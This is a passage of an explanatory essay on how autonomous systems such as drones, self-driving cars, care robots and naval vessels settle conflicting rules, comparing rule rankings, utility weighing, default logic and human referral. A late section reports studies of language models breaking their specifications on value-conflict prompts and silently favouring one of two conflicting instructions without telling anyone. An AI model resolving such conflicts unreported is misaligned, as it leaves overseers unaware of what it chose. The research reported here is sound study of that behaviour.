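The researchers demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone with orders to hunt enemy forces inside two designated zones. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because a prohibition protects cultural landmarks and the cemetery counts as one. In the other, an enemy convoy is surrounded by a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition rules out every attack, and a rule requires the drone to engage convoys. The search finds a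 release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. In the invented weapons data, the bomb has a 90% chance of success against a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. A missile has a 20% chance and endangers them within 20 feet. Because the bomb passed, the published procedure would not consider the missiles.

These demonstrations show that the logic works as designed when the inputs are right, but they don't test whether a drone can supply those inputs. Arkin and his colleagues called accurate target identification in the confusion of battle a major assumption of their research. If the sensors classify a farmer as a soldier with high confidence, the drone can kill a civilian even when every later step works correctly.

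No public source appears to document a fielded weapon that uses the governor. Arkin's group later adapted the idea to a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The recent proposal to turn rules of engagement into executable clauses, described above as a limit on weighing, has much the same structure as the governor. But the theory of ranking advanced mostly in work on self-driving cars, which must always choose some path when moving at speed, whereas the governor can always keep a drone from firing.

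### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its cars. Each *rule* is a function that gives every outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of a car that strays at most 1 metre over the lane divider and so scores 1 on the rule to stay in lane. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues recommend scoring the time spent above the limit instead of a yes or no, because a car that has to break the limit will then do so as briefly as possible. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

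A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with a partial order of priority. It may rank one rule above another, rank the two equally, or leave them unranked. Plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-ranked rule less than *y* does. In symbols, whenever *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), some *r*′ ranked above *r* has *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

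Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority, and taking a short route has the lowest. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle fall in between, and the rulebook does not rank these two rules against each other.

| Plan | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
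| *b*: squeeze past in lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c*: swing out | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| *d*: swing out wider | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Plan *b* is better than *a* because it does better on the highest rule and its only disadvantage is length. Plan *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter and otherwise the same. But neither *b* nor *c* is better than the other, so the rulebook permits both. If a regulator ranks staying in lane above clearance, *b* becomes the best plan, and *c* becomes the best under the opposite ranking.

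A designer can refine a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, by merging rules of equal rank into one, or by adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. This would suit military rules, which come in layers. Lawyers could fix the top of the order, a headquarters could add its rules of engagement below that, and a commander could then add the day's orders, without reversing any strict preference set at a higher level. The comparison between plans also cannot produce a cycle like the one among the three speed orders.

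The order of the rules can have uncomfortable effects, as one of nuTonomy's simulations shows. Two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid a collision. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake. When the rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, which is a harder crash but not the car's fault. A navy that ranked avoiding legal liability above reducing harm would get the same kind of result.

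Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production software has about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top but consider the order of the other groups open to discussion, and they want public regulation instead of engineers to settle the important parts.

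### Finding the best plan

A ranking also needs an algorithm to find the plan that best satisfies it. *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem for rules that may conflict. In February 2026, Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli published a general framework in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* that combines logical rules, optimisation goals and constraints. According to Iowa State University's announcement, *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, their algorithms generated plans efficiently and did better than standard methods in situations where those methods fail. The announcement gives no figures for this.

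Later measurements suggest that exact planning can be slow. In *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026) tested route planning on a road map with 321,270 junctions and four rules, one of them ranked above the other three. An existing exact method did not finish any of the test routes within five minutes, while the researchers' own search finished all but the three largest. Planning is slow largely because some rules are unranked. The planner must then keep every plan that no other plan beats, and the number of such plans can grow exponentially with the size of the map. A complete ranking removes most of that burden, but someone must then rank rules that they might have had good reason to leave unranked.

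Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues speed up the search further by treating violations within a small percentage of each other as equal. The tolerance is relative, and 1% of zero is zero, so if some plan fully obeys the highest rule, such as a prohibition, the search is sure to return at least one that does. It may also return plans that violate the rule, so the software still needs a strict comparison at the end.

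### How ranking relates to utility

A system with a complete ranking of its rules compares plans by the highest rule first, and by the next only if the plans tie. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic order* because dictionaries order words the same way. Whether a utility function could produce the same choices depends on how finely the rules measure violations.

No utility function can match a strict ranking of rules if violations vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. Suppose a utility function did match a ranking that puts risk to civilians above delay. At every level of risk, a plan with no delay must score higher than one with an hour's delay, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different levels of risk cannot overlap, because any plan with less risk outscores any plan with more. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole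 numbers), so each level of risk would have a fraction of its own. But a continuous range contains more levels of risk than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

If each violation is scored as a whole number from 0 to *K*, a weighted sum can reproduce the ranking exactly. The lowest rule gets a weight of 1, the next *K* + 1, the next (*K* + 1)², and so on. With three rules scored from 0 to 9, the weights are 100, 10 and 1, and the total is the three scores written as one number. A plan that obeys the top rule but breaks both lower rules as badly as possible scores 99, so it is still preferred to any plan that breaks the top rule, which scores at least 100.

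This match holds when outcomes are certain but fails when chance is involved. Suppose one plan carries a 5% chance of a one-point breach of the top rule, and another is certain to break the bottom rule by nine points. Their expected penalties are 5 and 9, so the weighted sum favors the first plan. Comparing expected violations rule by rule, from the top down, would favor the second. Rounding all probabilities to whole percentages restores the match because expected violations then have only 901 possible values. However, the weights become 811,801, 901 and 1, and for 15 rules the top weight would be about 10⁴¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding would erase the lower rules' penalties, and comparing the scores one rule at a time is safer.

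*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) approximates the ranking with weights that depend on a parameter *k*. As *k* grows, the lower rules become negligible beside the higher ones. For any two plans, a large enough *k* gives the same preference as the ranking. This does not contradict Debreu, because whatever *k* is chosen, two plans that are almost tied on the top rule may need a larger one.

Designers who rank rules in advance may still have to weigh rules of equal rank against each other. Equal rank alone makes one plan better than another only if it does at least as well on each of those rules and better on at least one. To compare other plans, a designer has to merge the rules, for instance into a weighted sum. A rulebook with all its rules in one merged group is a utility function of the kind described above, and a rulebook with one rule per level is a strict ranking. Most practical designs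 would fall in between, so the disagreement is about which rules belong at the same level.

### Predictable, reviewable and closed to bargaining

The best argument for ranking is that no gain should override certain rules, such as the ban on directing attacks at civilians. If breaking that ban carries only a finite penalty, a large enough estimate of advantage can outweigh it, even if the estimate is wrong because an analyst overstated a target's value or an enemy planted false information. If the ban ranks first and the force can obey it by holding fire, no estimate of advantage can override it. Wongpiromsarn makes the same point about cars in Iowa State University's announcement: "Safety shouldn't be balanced against other goals".

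Ranking is also more predictable in one respect, because a commander who knows that the ban ranks first can rule out a class of actions without knowing what is at stake under the lower rules. If the rules were weighed instead, he would also need to know how large those stakes might become.

After an incident, investigators can explain why one plan was chosen over another by finding the highest-ranked rule on which the two differed. In the nuTonomy simulation, this would be the rule about fault, and a critic could object to its rank without disputing any other part of the design. Researchers at Iowa State University present this as a benefit for regulators and courts, and contrast it with a single score, which obscures the reasons for a choice. The contrast is somewhat unfair to weighing, because software can also log each term of the sum. But a ranked choice takes less arithmetic to explain,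 which matters to a commander or a judge.

Ranking suits some legal rules better than others. The ban on attacking civilians fits easily at the top, but proportionality is a comparison between expected harm and expected advantage. Ranking the avoidance of harm above advantage would forbid every attack that endangers a civilian, which the law does not do, and ranking advantage first would permit massacres. This is why the ethical governor needed its table of tolerable damage, which makes the comparison in advance, in five coarse steps.

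### Trivial gains and acceptable risks

Under a strict ranking, a trivial gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose a military drone is carrying blood to a field hospital, and avoiding harm to people on the ground ranks above prompt delivery. The northern route takes two hours, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing onto someone, while the southern route takes 20 minutes but doubles that chance. Under the ranking, the drone must take the northern route no matter how many patients would die waiting.

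The standard reply is to add thresholds. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk and an acceptable limit, and counts only the excess:

excess risk = max(risk − limit, 0)

With a limit of 5 in 100,000, both routes have an excess of zero on the first rule, so the second rule decides and the drone flies south. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, turns this into a search that starts with the highest-ranked rule. At each rule, the search keeps all the plans within the limit, or those with the least excess if none are, and then applies the next rule to the plans it kept. The search can stop at any time and report how far its plan might be from the best one, provided the designer knows how quickly risk can change when the plan changes slightly. She tested it on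 an artificial problem and a simulated highway merge.

Thresholds mostly shift the problem to other cases. If bad weather raises the two risks to 6 and 7 in 100,000, both are over the limit and the drone again flies north to avoid a tiny extra risk. Below the limit, the drone ignores differences in risk, so it would choose a route with a risk of 4.9 in 100,000 over one with 0.1 to save a single minute. Over 20,000 flights, drones making that choice would hit about one more person on the ground. Giving risk a weight instead would avoid both results, because the choice would depend on how much time each route saved. Thresholds are still a large improvement on strict ranking, and a designer can reduce the harm by adding a lower-ranked rule that penalises any risk remaining below the limit.

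The limits also determine much of what the ranking seemed to determine. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on a pavement. Avoiding collisions ranks first and staying in lane second, above passenger comfort and traffic flow. Slowing down makes a collision more likely, because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross, but makes any impact less severe.

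| Plan | Chance of hitting someone | Impact speed squared | When it is the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | The limit tolerates a 0.1% chance of a collision |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | The limit applies to the worst case and lies between 175 and 225 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | No collision risk is acceptable, and neither is moving 1 metre out of lane |
| Move 1 metre out of lane | 0 | 0 | No collision risk is acceptable, but moving 1 metre out of lane is |

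The ranking is the same in every row, but Wongpiromsarn concludes that no plan is best for everyone, because the choice depends on how risk is measured and how much is acceptable. Predicting what a ranked system will do therefore requires knowing its risk limits as well as the order of its rules. For a weapon, those limits deserve as much legal scrutiny as the ranking.

### Conflicts within one rule, and the cost of doing nothing

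The four simultaneous pirate attacks, in which a duty conflicts with itself, remain a problem for ranking. A violation score can help a little, since it favors a plan that saves two merchant ships over a plan that saves one. If the escort can save only one, the designer can write a separate rule for each ship and give all four equal rank. But every plan then does better on one rule and worse on another, so the rulebook permits them all. To choose among them, the designer has to merge the four rules with weights.

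When rules of equal rank are weighed against each other, the weights matter as they do in any other utility function. Censi and colleagues simulated a car that has to change lanes before an intersection, with equally ranked rules against changing lanes too close to the intersection and against sharp turns. They merged the two rules into a weighted sum, and the best path changed with the weight. Ranking offers no alternative to weighing in such cases, but it confines weighing to considerations of the same rank. This gives some protection, because errors in those weights cannot cause a breach of a higher rule.

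Another weakness of the ethical governor is that it treats inaction as safe. Whenever a check fails, the drone holds fire, without any estimate of the harm this might cause. This is reasonable for a planned strike, since delaying an attack on a convoy rarely leads to disaster, but much less reasonable when the drone is protecting someone. If a gunman in a cemetery were shooting at villagers, the prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks would block the drone's response, just as it did at the funeral.

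Rulebooks avoid part of this problem. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility, so doing nothing is scored for violations like any other plan. Holding fire would violate a rule to protect people under attack, but the drone would still hold fire if that rule ranked below the prohibition on firing near landmarks. If the rule ranked higher, the drone might shell a cathedral to stop a single rifleman.

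Neither order matches the law. Cultural property can lose its protection when an enemy uses it for military purposes, but even then the attack must be proportionate and the attacker must take precautions. The governor's rule has no exception for military use and applies whenever an identified target is near a landmark. Moving the rule up or down the ranking would not add that exception.

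## The case for reasoning about exceptions and circumstances

The rule against firing near a cemetery would work better with an exception for enemies who shoot from one. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross made the classic case that circumstances determine when a rule can be overridden. He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, helping others and not harming them. He called these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each is binding unless it conflicts with a weightier one. For example, someone who could prevent a serious accident by breaking a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose ought to do so.

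Ross thought that no fixed ranking could settle all such conflicts. Preventing an accident matters more than keeping a lunch appointment, but a solemn promise can matter more than a small favour to a stranger, so neither promising nor helping always comes first. He also rejected deciding by adding up the good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. A method that counts only the good produced favours breaking the promise. Ross found that plainly wrong, because having made a promise is itself a reason to keep it. A designer could meet this objection by adding a penalty for breaking a promise, so the example is a stronger objection to counting only outcomes than to using numbers.

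Ross held that a duty overridden by another still leaves something to be done. The person who missed lunch owes the friend an apology. A ship that abandons a search because it is low on fuel should report the sailor's last known position, drop a life raft and ask other vessels to take over. Software that applies the higher-priority rule and discards the other would omit these remaining duties.

Ross offered no procedure for deciding which duty is weightier, which leaves a programmer little to implement. He followed Aristotle in holding that the decision "rests with perception". In his view, a thoughtful person considers the whole situation and forms a judgement, which may be mistaken.

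### Default rules

In classical logic, new information never overturns a conclusion that follows from what one already knew. Defeasible logics drop this property, so that a program can conclude that a ship should head for port and withdraw the conclusion when it learns about a missing sailor. The American philosopher John Horty used a logic of this kind in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) to make reasoning like Ross's precise. Each reason becomes a default rule of the form A → B, meaning that if A holds, then B follows unless something interferes. Some defaults are stronger than others. A default is

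- *triggered* if its condition A holds,
- *conflicted* if B contradicts other conclusions that the program has accepted,
- *defeated* if a stronger triggered default supports a conclusion that contradicts B.

The program looks for a set containing every default that is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated, and no others. It then acts on the conclusions of those defaults.

Four defaults are enough for a simple version of the drone ship's problem. From weakest to strongest, they are:

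1. If the ship has orders to return, it heads for port.
2. If someone reports a sailor overboard, it turns back to search.
3. If fuel falls to the amount needed to get home, it heads for port.
4. If the sailor is in sight, it stays until the sailor is aboard.

| What the ship knows | Triggered defaults | Action |
|---|---|---|
| It has orders to return | 1 | Head for port |
| A sailor is also missing | 1, 2 | Search |
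| Fuel is also low | 1, 2, 3 | Head for port |
| The sailor is also in sight | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Stay |

Each new fact reverses the action without any change to the rules. This is little more than a ranking with conditions attached, but Horty's logic also has two features that a plain ranking lacks. First, a default can change the priority between other defaults. For example, a storm warning could put the third rule above the fourth, because a ship that runs out of fuel in a storm may sink with the sailor aboard. Second, a default can exclude another from consideration. If a headcount finds everyone aboard, the report of a missing sailor is no longer a reason to search. Low fuel, by contrast, leaves that reason in place, so the ship should still ask others to search.

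The logic does not supply the priorities. If no one had ranked the third and fourth defaults, heading for port and staying would both be acceptable conclusions when fuel was low and the sailor came into sight. The program could choose one arbitrarily or accept only what the two conclusions have in common, which here is nothing.

Default rules suit the law of armed conflict because much of that law already consists of rules with exceptions. For example, a force may not attack a military hospital, but the hospital can lose this protection if the enemy uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit harmful acts. Even then, protection ends only after the enemy ignores a warning, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. A programmer can write this as a default, an exception and a condition on the exception, in nearly the same order as the treaty. Proportionality is harder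 to write this way, because an exception that begins "unless the expected harm is excessive" still requires a way to compare the harm with the military advantage.

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, include warfare among the fields in which technology will need built-in norms. They object to two common designs, one that makes forbidden actions unavailable and one that gives the agent rules it must follow. They want agents to be able to reason about the norms instead. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* describes the difficulty this creates, which is that a responsible agent must respect the norms that apply to it but also depart from them when blind obedience would make things worse.

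### Rules with exceptions for a care robot

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) give a detailed example of such rules from health care in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. They imagine a robot that reminds people at home to take their medicine and can administer it. If someone refuses, respect for the person's autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, and preventing harm is a reason to make sure that the person gets the medicine. The researchers doubt that either principle should always come first, since the harm might be negligible and the intrusion grave. Their solution depends on whether the medicine is critical to the person's health, as insulin is and a vitamin tablet usually isn't, and on how urgently the person needs it.

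They map the decision on a *decision ladder*, a diagram based on the work of Jens Rasmussen. The left side goes up from an alert to a diagnosis. A timer goes off, the robot offers the medicine, the person refuses, and the robot establishes whether the medicine is critical and urgent. At the top, someone predicts the consequences of each option and compares them with the goals. The right side leads down from the chosen goal to tasks, procedures and action. It usually has a single path, but here it has four, one for each combination of circumstances that the rules distinguish.

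Doctors, nurses, carers and patients decide at the top level which goal prevails in which circumstances and write the rules to match, while the robot handles the lower levels. Townsend and colleagues say explicitly that the robot makes no moral choice and only carries out one that people have made. They suggest that these people use a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls and choose as if they did not know which position they would occupy, so that any of them might turn out to be the patient.

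Every rule has the form "when A then B unless C". A programmer could write "if A and not C, then B" instead, but the researchers kept "unless" on the advice of lawyers, ethicists and others. They also find it easier to read when a rule has several exceptions. The example produces four rules:

| Medicine | Circumstance | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High urgency | Administers it and calls for support immediately |
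| Critical | Moderate or low urgency | Stands off for two hours, then administers it and calls for support |
| Not critical | Fewer than 10 refusals in a row | Does not administer it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | 10 refusals in a row | Calls for support and resets the counter |

The researchers then translate the rules into a formal language that software can process, but the translation alters them. In the code, the robot administers critical medicine within one minute unless the urgency is *below* medium, in which case it has two hours. At medium urgency, the robot therefore waits two hours under the English rules but acts within one minute under the code. The code also treats the two hours as a deadline rather than a waiting period, so the robot could return after five minutes. These differences would matter to someone refusing an antibiotic. The error is harmless in an illustration,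 but it happened with only four rules, and a rulebook for a warship would have many more.

An important exception may also be missing. In many countries, a competent adult may refuse even life-saving treatment, but the first rule includes no condition about competence, so a lawyer would probably want to add another "unless". Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that anyone has found all the exceptions, and only provides a way to add more. They leave interviews with stakeholders to future work, so it is still unknown whether doctors and patients would agree on these rules.

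A navy could use the same method, with officers and lawyers at the top of the ladder before a mission. For the patrol ship that finds people in the water, one rule might be "go to them unless the water is warm and they have life jackets". This rule depends on the same circumstances as the calculation of expected loss, but it is cruder because it responds only when conditions cross a threshold set beforehand, while the calculation can respond to any change in the risk. But an officer can read the rule in a few seconds and know what the ship will do.

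### Four pirate attacks and a memo

Jones and colleagues ask what an agent needs to know when a conflict arises that nobody has written an exception for. They outline a five-step procedure in which the agent recognises that the conflict is new, works out what kind it is, looks for further information that might be relevant, compares possible courses of action and chooses one, and then checks whether the conflict has gone away. They have not built an agent that does all this, but they use simulations to identify the knowledge each step requires.

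The researchers ran the scenario of four simultaneous pirate attacks 1,000 times, with the merchant ships in different positions. The pirates have some chance of getting aboard each minute, and they succeed 95% of the time if nobody intervenes. If the drone ship arrives first, the attack fails. The drone ship can go to the nearest attack, to the ship with the highest ransom, or to the one with the largest *marginal gain*, which combines the ransom with the chance of arriving in time.

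Distance matters so much because a merchant ship's chance of staying free falls quickly during an attack. If 5% of ships escape a 30-minute attack without help, and the chance of boarding is the same in every minute, that chance is about 9.5% per minute (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). A ship then has a 37% chance of still being free after 10 minutes and a 14% chance after 20. Going to the nearer ship, 10 minutes away, therefore improves its chances by about 32 percentage points, while going to the farther one, 20 minutes away, improves them by about 9. The escort should go to the farther ship only if its ransom is almost four times as high. A rule that always sends the escort to the nearest attack or to the richest ship leaves out either ransom or distance.

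Marginal gain did best, and the differences among all three strategies were statistically significant. But the simulation scored each strategy by the ransom it avoided, which is what marginal gain tries to maximise, so accurate estimates would practically guarantee this result. The scenario is more useful as an example of what Jones and colleagues call reframing. Protecting merchant ships is a duty, but once the software treats each unprotected ship as a cost, it can choose which of the four to protect.

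The advantage depends on the estimates staying up to date. In a second version, two of the merchant ships have water cannons, which can drive off a typical pirate attack. Previously, only the largest tankers carried them, and the drone ship learns of the change from a command memo. If it ignores the memo, it makes some wasted trips and avoids less ransom than it expects, whereas using the memo lets it correct its estimates before it has seen a water cannon in use. The researchers point out that the same claim in a random social media post might not deserve the same trust.

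Nobody could have written "unless the merchant ship has water cannons" into the rules before anyone expected small merchant ships to have them. An agent that reasons about circumstances needs a way to use new facts in its decisions and reject false ones.

Sometimes a new use for equipment removes the conflict. In another scenario, pirates threaten a merchant ship just as the drone ship detects an unidentified object adrift, which it has a duty to inspect. If the drone ship leaves, it may never find the object again. But it carries a small aircraft for tracking lifeboats, and can send the aircraft to mark the object with a beacon while the ship deals with the pirates. The researchers report no simulation results for this case, but it illustrates how a method for choosing between two rules can distract from a third action that satisfies both.

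### Abandoning a sailor in sight

The sailor-overboard simulations led Jones and colleagues in the opposite direction, from utility to duty. The ship rescued roughly 30% to 44% of the sailors and got home in roughly 85% to 100% of the runs, depending on the fuel margin and the weight given to a rescue. The researchers then noticed that some of the well-tuned policies, which had looked like sensible compromises, made the ship turn back after it had spotted the sailor.

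An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a rescue counts half as much as a return to base. The ship has found the sailor and has a 95% chance of completing the rescue if it stays, but staying leaves only a 40% chance of reaching port. The expected utilities are:

- Staying: 0.5 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.40 = 0.875
- Leaving: 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The software abandons the sailors. In the published simulations, the weight on a rescue ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. If these weights are plain ratios of the value of a rescue to the value of a return to base, then every setting valued the return more, which would explain why the software left.

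Most people would accept that a search for someone out of sight must end at some point, but would regard rescue as a duty once they had seen the person in the water. The researchers therefore tried a policy under which the ship turned back somewhat earlier than under the other policies if it had found nobody, but stayed until the rescue was complete once it had spotted the sailor. This policy did nearly as well on both measures as the best of the others, and the ship never left behind a sailor it had spotted. The policy is in effect a default rule with one exception, much like the third and fourth rules in the worked example.

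Following this rule does little harm partly because the scenario always lets a ship that has spotted the sailor complete the rescue eventually. In a storm or under fire, a ship with the same rule might run out of fuel while waiting beside someone it could not save.

A defender of weighing can also reply that the utility function was incomplete. With a penalty of 0.2 for abandoning someone in sight, leaving would score 0.8 in the example above, and the ship would stay. That is true, but the researchers recognised the problem because they knew how people think about rescue, not because of anything in the trade-off between rescues and returns. Writing the duty as a rule also has a practical advantage, since a penalty of 0.2 would stop working if someone later changed the other weights.

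Jones and colleagues conclude from the two scenarios that an agent facing a new conflict should often start by deciding how to frame it. It might turn a duty into a cost, as with the pirates, or a cost into a duty, as with the sailor. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the people running their simulations did the reframing. They also did not test what human subjects would decide, because they thought the information they had identified was evidently relevant. That assumption seems safe for the sailor but less so for the pirates, since some people might object to a navy that protects ships according to their ransom, and might prefer to help the crew in the greatest danger.

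### When people accept rule-breaking

Some direct evidence on how people make exceptions comes from a study of queues. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 407 people online when it was acceptable to cut in line, and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. The 25 situations took place at a deli, at an airport security check and outside a bathroom. At the deli, for example, one customer needed to replace a dropped soup spoon, a diabetic urgently needed sugar, and a third person wanted a sandwich.

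Participants' judgments varied by degrees from one situation to the next, and no simple rule explained the pattern. The researchers tested the rule that people may skip the line if they don't want the main service, which fits the spoon case but fails elsewhere. Participants were less willing to accept line-cutting when it made things worse for the people waiting, and their judgments were most strongly linked to their answers about what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. The benefit to the person cutting had no detectable influence. Participants also judged the airport differently from the other two places, which suggests that in some settings they applied the rule against cutting without much thought about consequences.

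Awad and colleagues conclude that people combine three ways of thinking: following rules, comparing outcomes, and asking what everyone could agree to. The first two resemble the duty and utility framings in the naval scenarios. Levine and colleagues (2024) develop the third into a test in which the decision-maker imagines the people affected negotiating. The result of this "virtual bargain" indicates whether breaking the rule is permissible.

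Software can learn such judgements fairly well. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in a summary under the same title, report on a model that represents the situation, estimates how it affects people, and then predicts whether a participant would accept line-cutting. It was right 78.7% of the time. They present this as an improvement on standard machine learning, but XGBoost, a widely used method, was just as accurate, and the new model's clear advantage over it was in training time. They also seem to have trained and tested the model on the same 25 situations, so the result is probably weak evidence of how well it would predict judgements about unfamiliar excuses. Even perfect predictions would only show what people think, and a majority can be wrong about military targets as well as queues.

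### When language models face conflicting principles

Large language models provide evidence on a larger scale, because their developers train them on written principles, called model specifications, that can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set two of them against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Following this instruction conflicts with serving the business well.

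The researchers gave more than 300,000 such requests to 12 leading models of the time. For each value, they rated every response from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of them did in over 70,000. Some of this reflects different training, since the models came from four companies. But the five OpenAI models, which shared a published specification, also disagreed with each other in many cases.

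The disagreements helped locate faults in that specification. All five OpenAI models broke it in 0.7% of the sampled cases where they agreed most closely, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In some of these cases, the specification's principles plainly conflicted. Models had to assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with harm, so if a request could serve either research or an attack, both answering and refusing broke a principle.

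Checking for compliance was also difficult. Three language models acted as judges, and each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. One flagged 48% as problematic and the others about 36%. Many disagreements were about what the principles meant. For example, the judges differed on whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution is inaccurate if everything in it is true. The compliance figures are therefore only as reliable as the judges' interpretations. The researchers also designed the requests to be hard, so the rates do not describe everyday use.

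OpenAI's specification combines several of the methods discussed so far. According to *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), each section has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level prevails over a lower one. Within the sections, some principles are hard boundaries, some are defaults, and others are guides for unclear cases. This structure can't resolve a conflict between two principles at the same level unless one states an exception. Rulebooks have the same problem with rules of equal rank.

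A model may also settle a conflict without telling anyone. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of instructions to adopt opposing personas, with no indication of which should prevail. When asked directly, the models often recognised that the instructions were incompatible. While doing the task, they rarely mentioned the conflict and frequently favoured one persona, and even responses that looked like compromises could lean to one side. The study covers only eight pairs of personas and single prompts in English, and its findings may not hold for larger models. A commander would still want to know whether a system had received two incompatible orders and chosen one without reporting the conflict.

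### Too many exceptions, and too few

Each yes-or-no circumstance that can affect a decision doubles the number of possible combinations, so 10 circumstances produce 1,024 combinations and 20 produce more than a million. Designers don't have to write a rule for each combination, because the defaults cover most of them. But any combination could contain an interaction that nobody intended, so each exception makes testing much harder. An enemy can also exploit exceptions. For instance, if a ship stays beside any sailor in sight, an enemy can strand it with a dummy.

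Cases for which the system has no exception are more dangerous, because default reasoning treats them as ordinary. Before the memo about water cannons, the drone ship would have had no information showing that its usual estimates were out of date. Awad and colleagues note that learning from examples does not escape this problem. Learned exceptions fail when a case differs too much from the training examples, just as written rules fail when they are too general for an unusual case. Reasoning from earlier dilemmas has a similar weakness. Jones and colleagues point out that a program that looks up the most similar past case may miss a subtle difference that should change the answer.

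Rules can be improved over time by learning from cases where agents break them. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a system that monitors behaviour, classifies each act of disobedience and sends it to the appropriate procedure. Some acts lead to a sanction and are also recorded as a sign that the rule may need reform. A navy could review these records after every patrol and add missing exceptions to its rules. This would help later ships more than the one that first met the problem.

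Choosing how to frame a conflict also requires a standard, as combining the naval scenarios shows. Suppose pirates attack four merchant ships, and the drone ship has already come within sight of one whose crew are in the water. The sailor-overboard case suggests that it should stay with the people it has found, but the piracy case suggests that it should go wherever it can do the most good, which might be another ship. An agent that picks the framing with the better expected outcome is still weighing utility, and one that always puts duty first is following a fixed ranking. An agent that does neither needs a reason for using one framing in some cases and the other in others.

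Levine's imagined negotiation is a promising source of such reasons. Before a voyage, sailors might well agree that a ship should never abandon one of them once it has found him, if following the rule would do little harm. Merchant captains who did not know which of them the pirates would attack might agree to send the escort where it would prevent the most losses. The same negotiation would then support duty in the first case and utility in the second. But the sailors would need to know how much harm counts as little, and the captains would have to compare ransoms with lives, so the negotiators would have to supply the weights themselves. Officers and lawyers can hold that negotiation ashore for the conflicts they foresee. For the rest, the ship would have to simulate it using whatever information it has about the people involved, or consult someone.

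## The case for leaving the conflict to a person

One reason to refer a conflict to a person is that a person can find out things that nobody built into the patrol ship's software. An officer ashore who hears about people in the water, for example, can check whether another vessel is already on its way. A second reason is put forward in *LAWS and the Law* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), where Schieman (2022) argues in detail that applying several laws at once takes an understanding that machines lack.

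### What following the law demands

Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, responds to Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor. In a 2009 book, Arkin argued that armed robots need only follow the law better than soldiers do, not perfectly. He cited a US Army survey in which troops returning from Iraq expressed tolerance for abuse and torture, and noted that a robot would not act out of anger or fear. Schieman agrees that preventing such harm would be an excellent reason to adopt these weapons, but he objects that the argument assumes a machine can follow the law at all. Soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires, and Schieman gives three reasons why a machine would struggle even to understand it.

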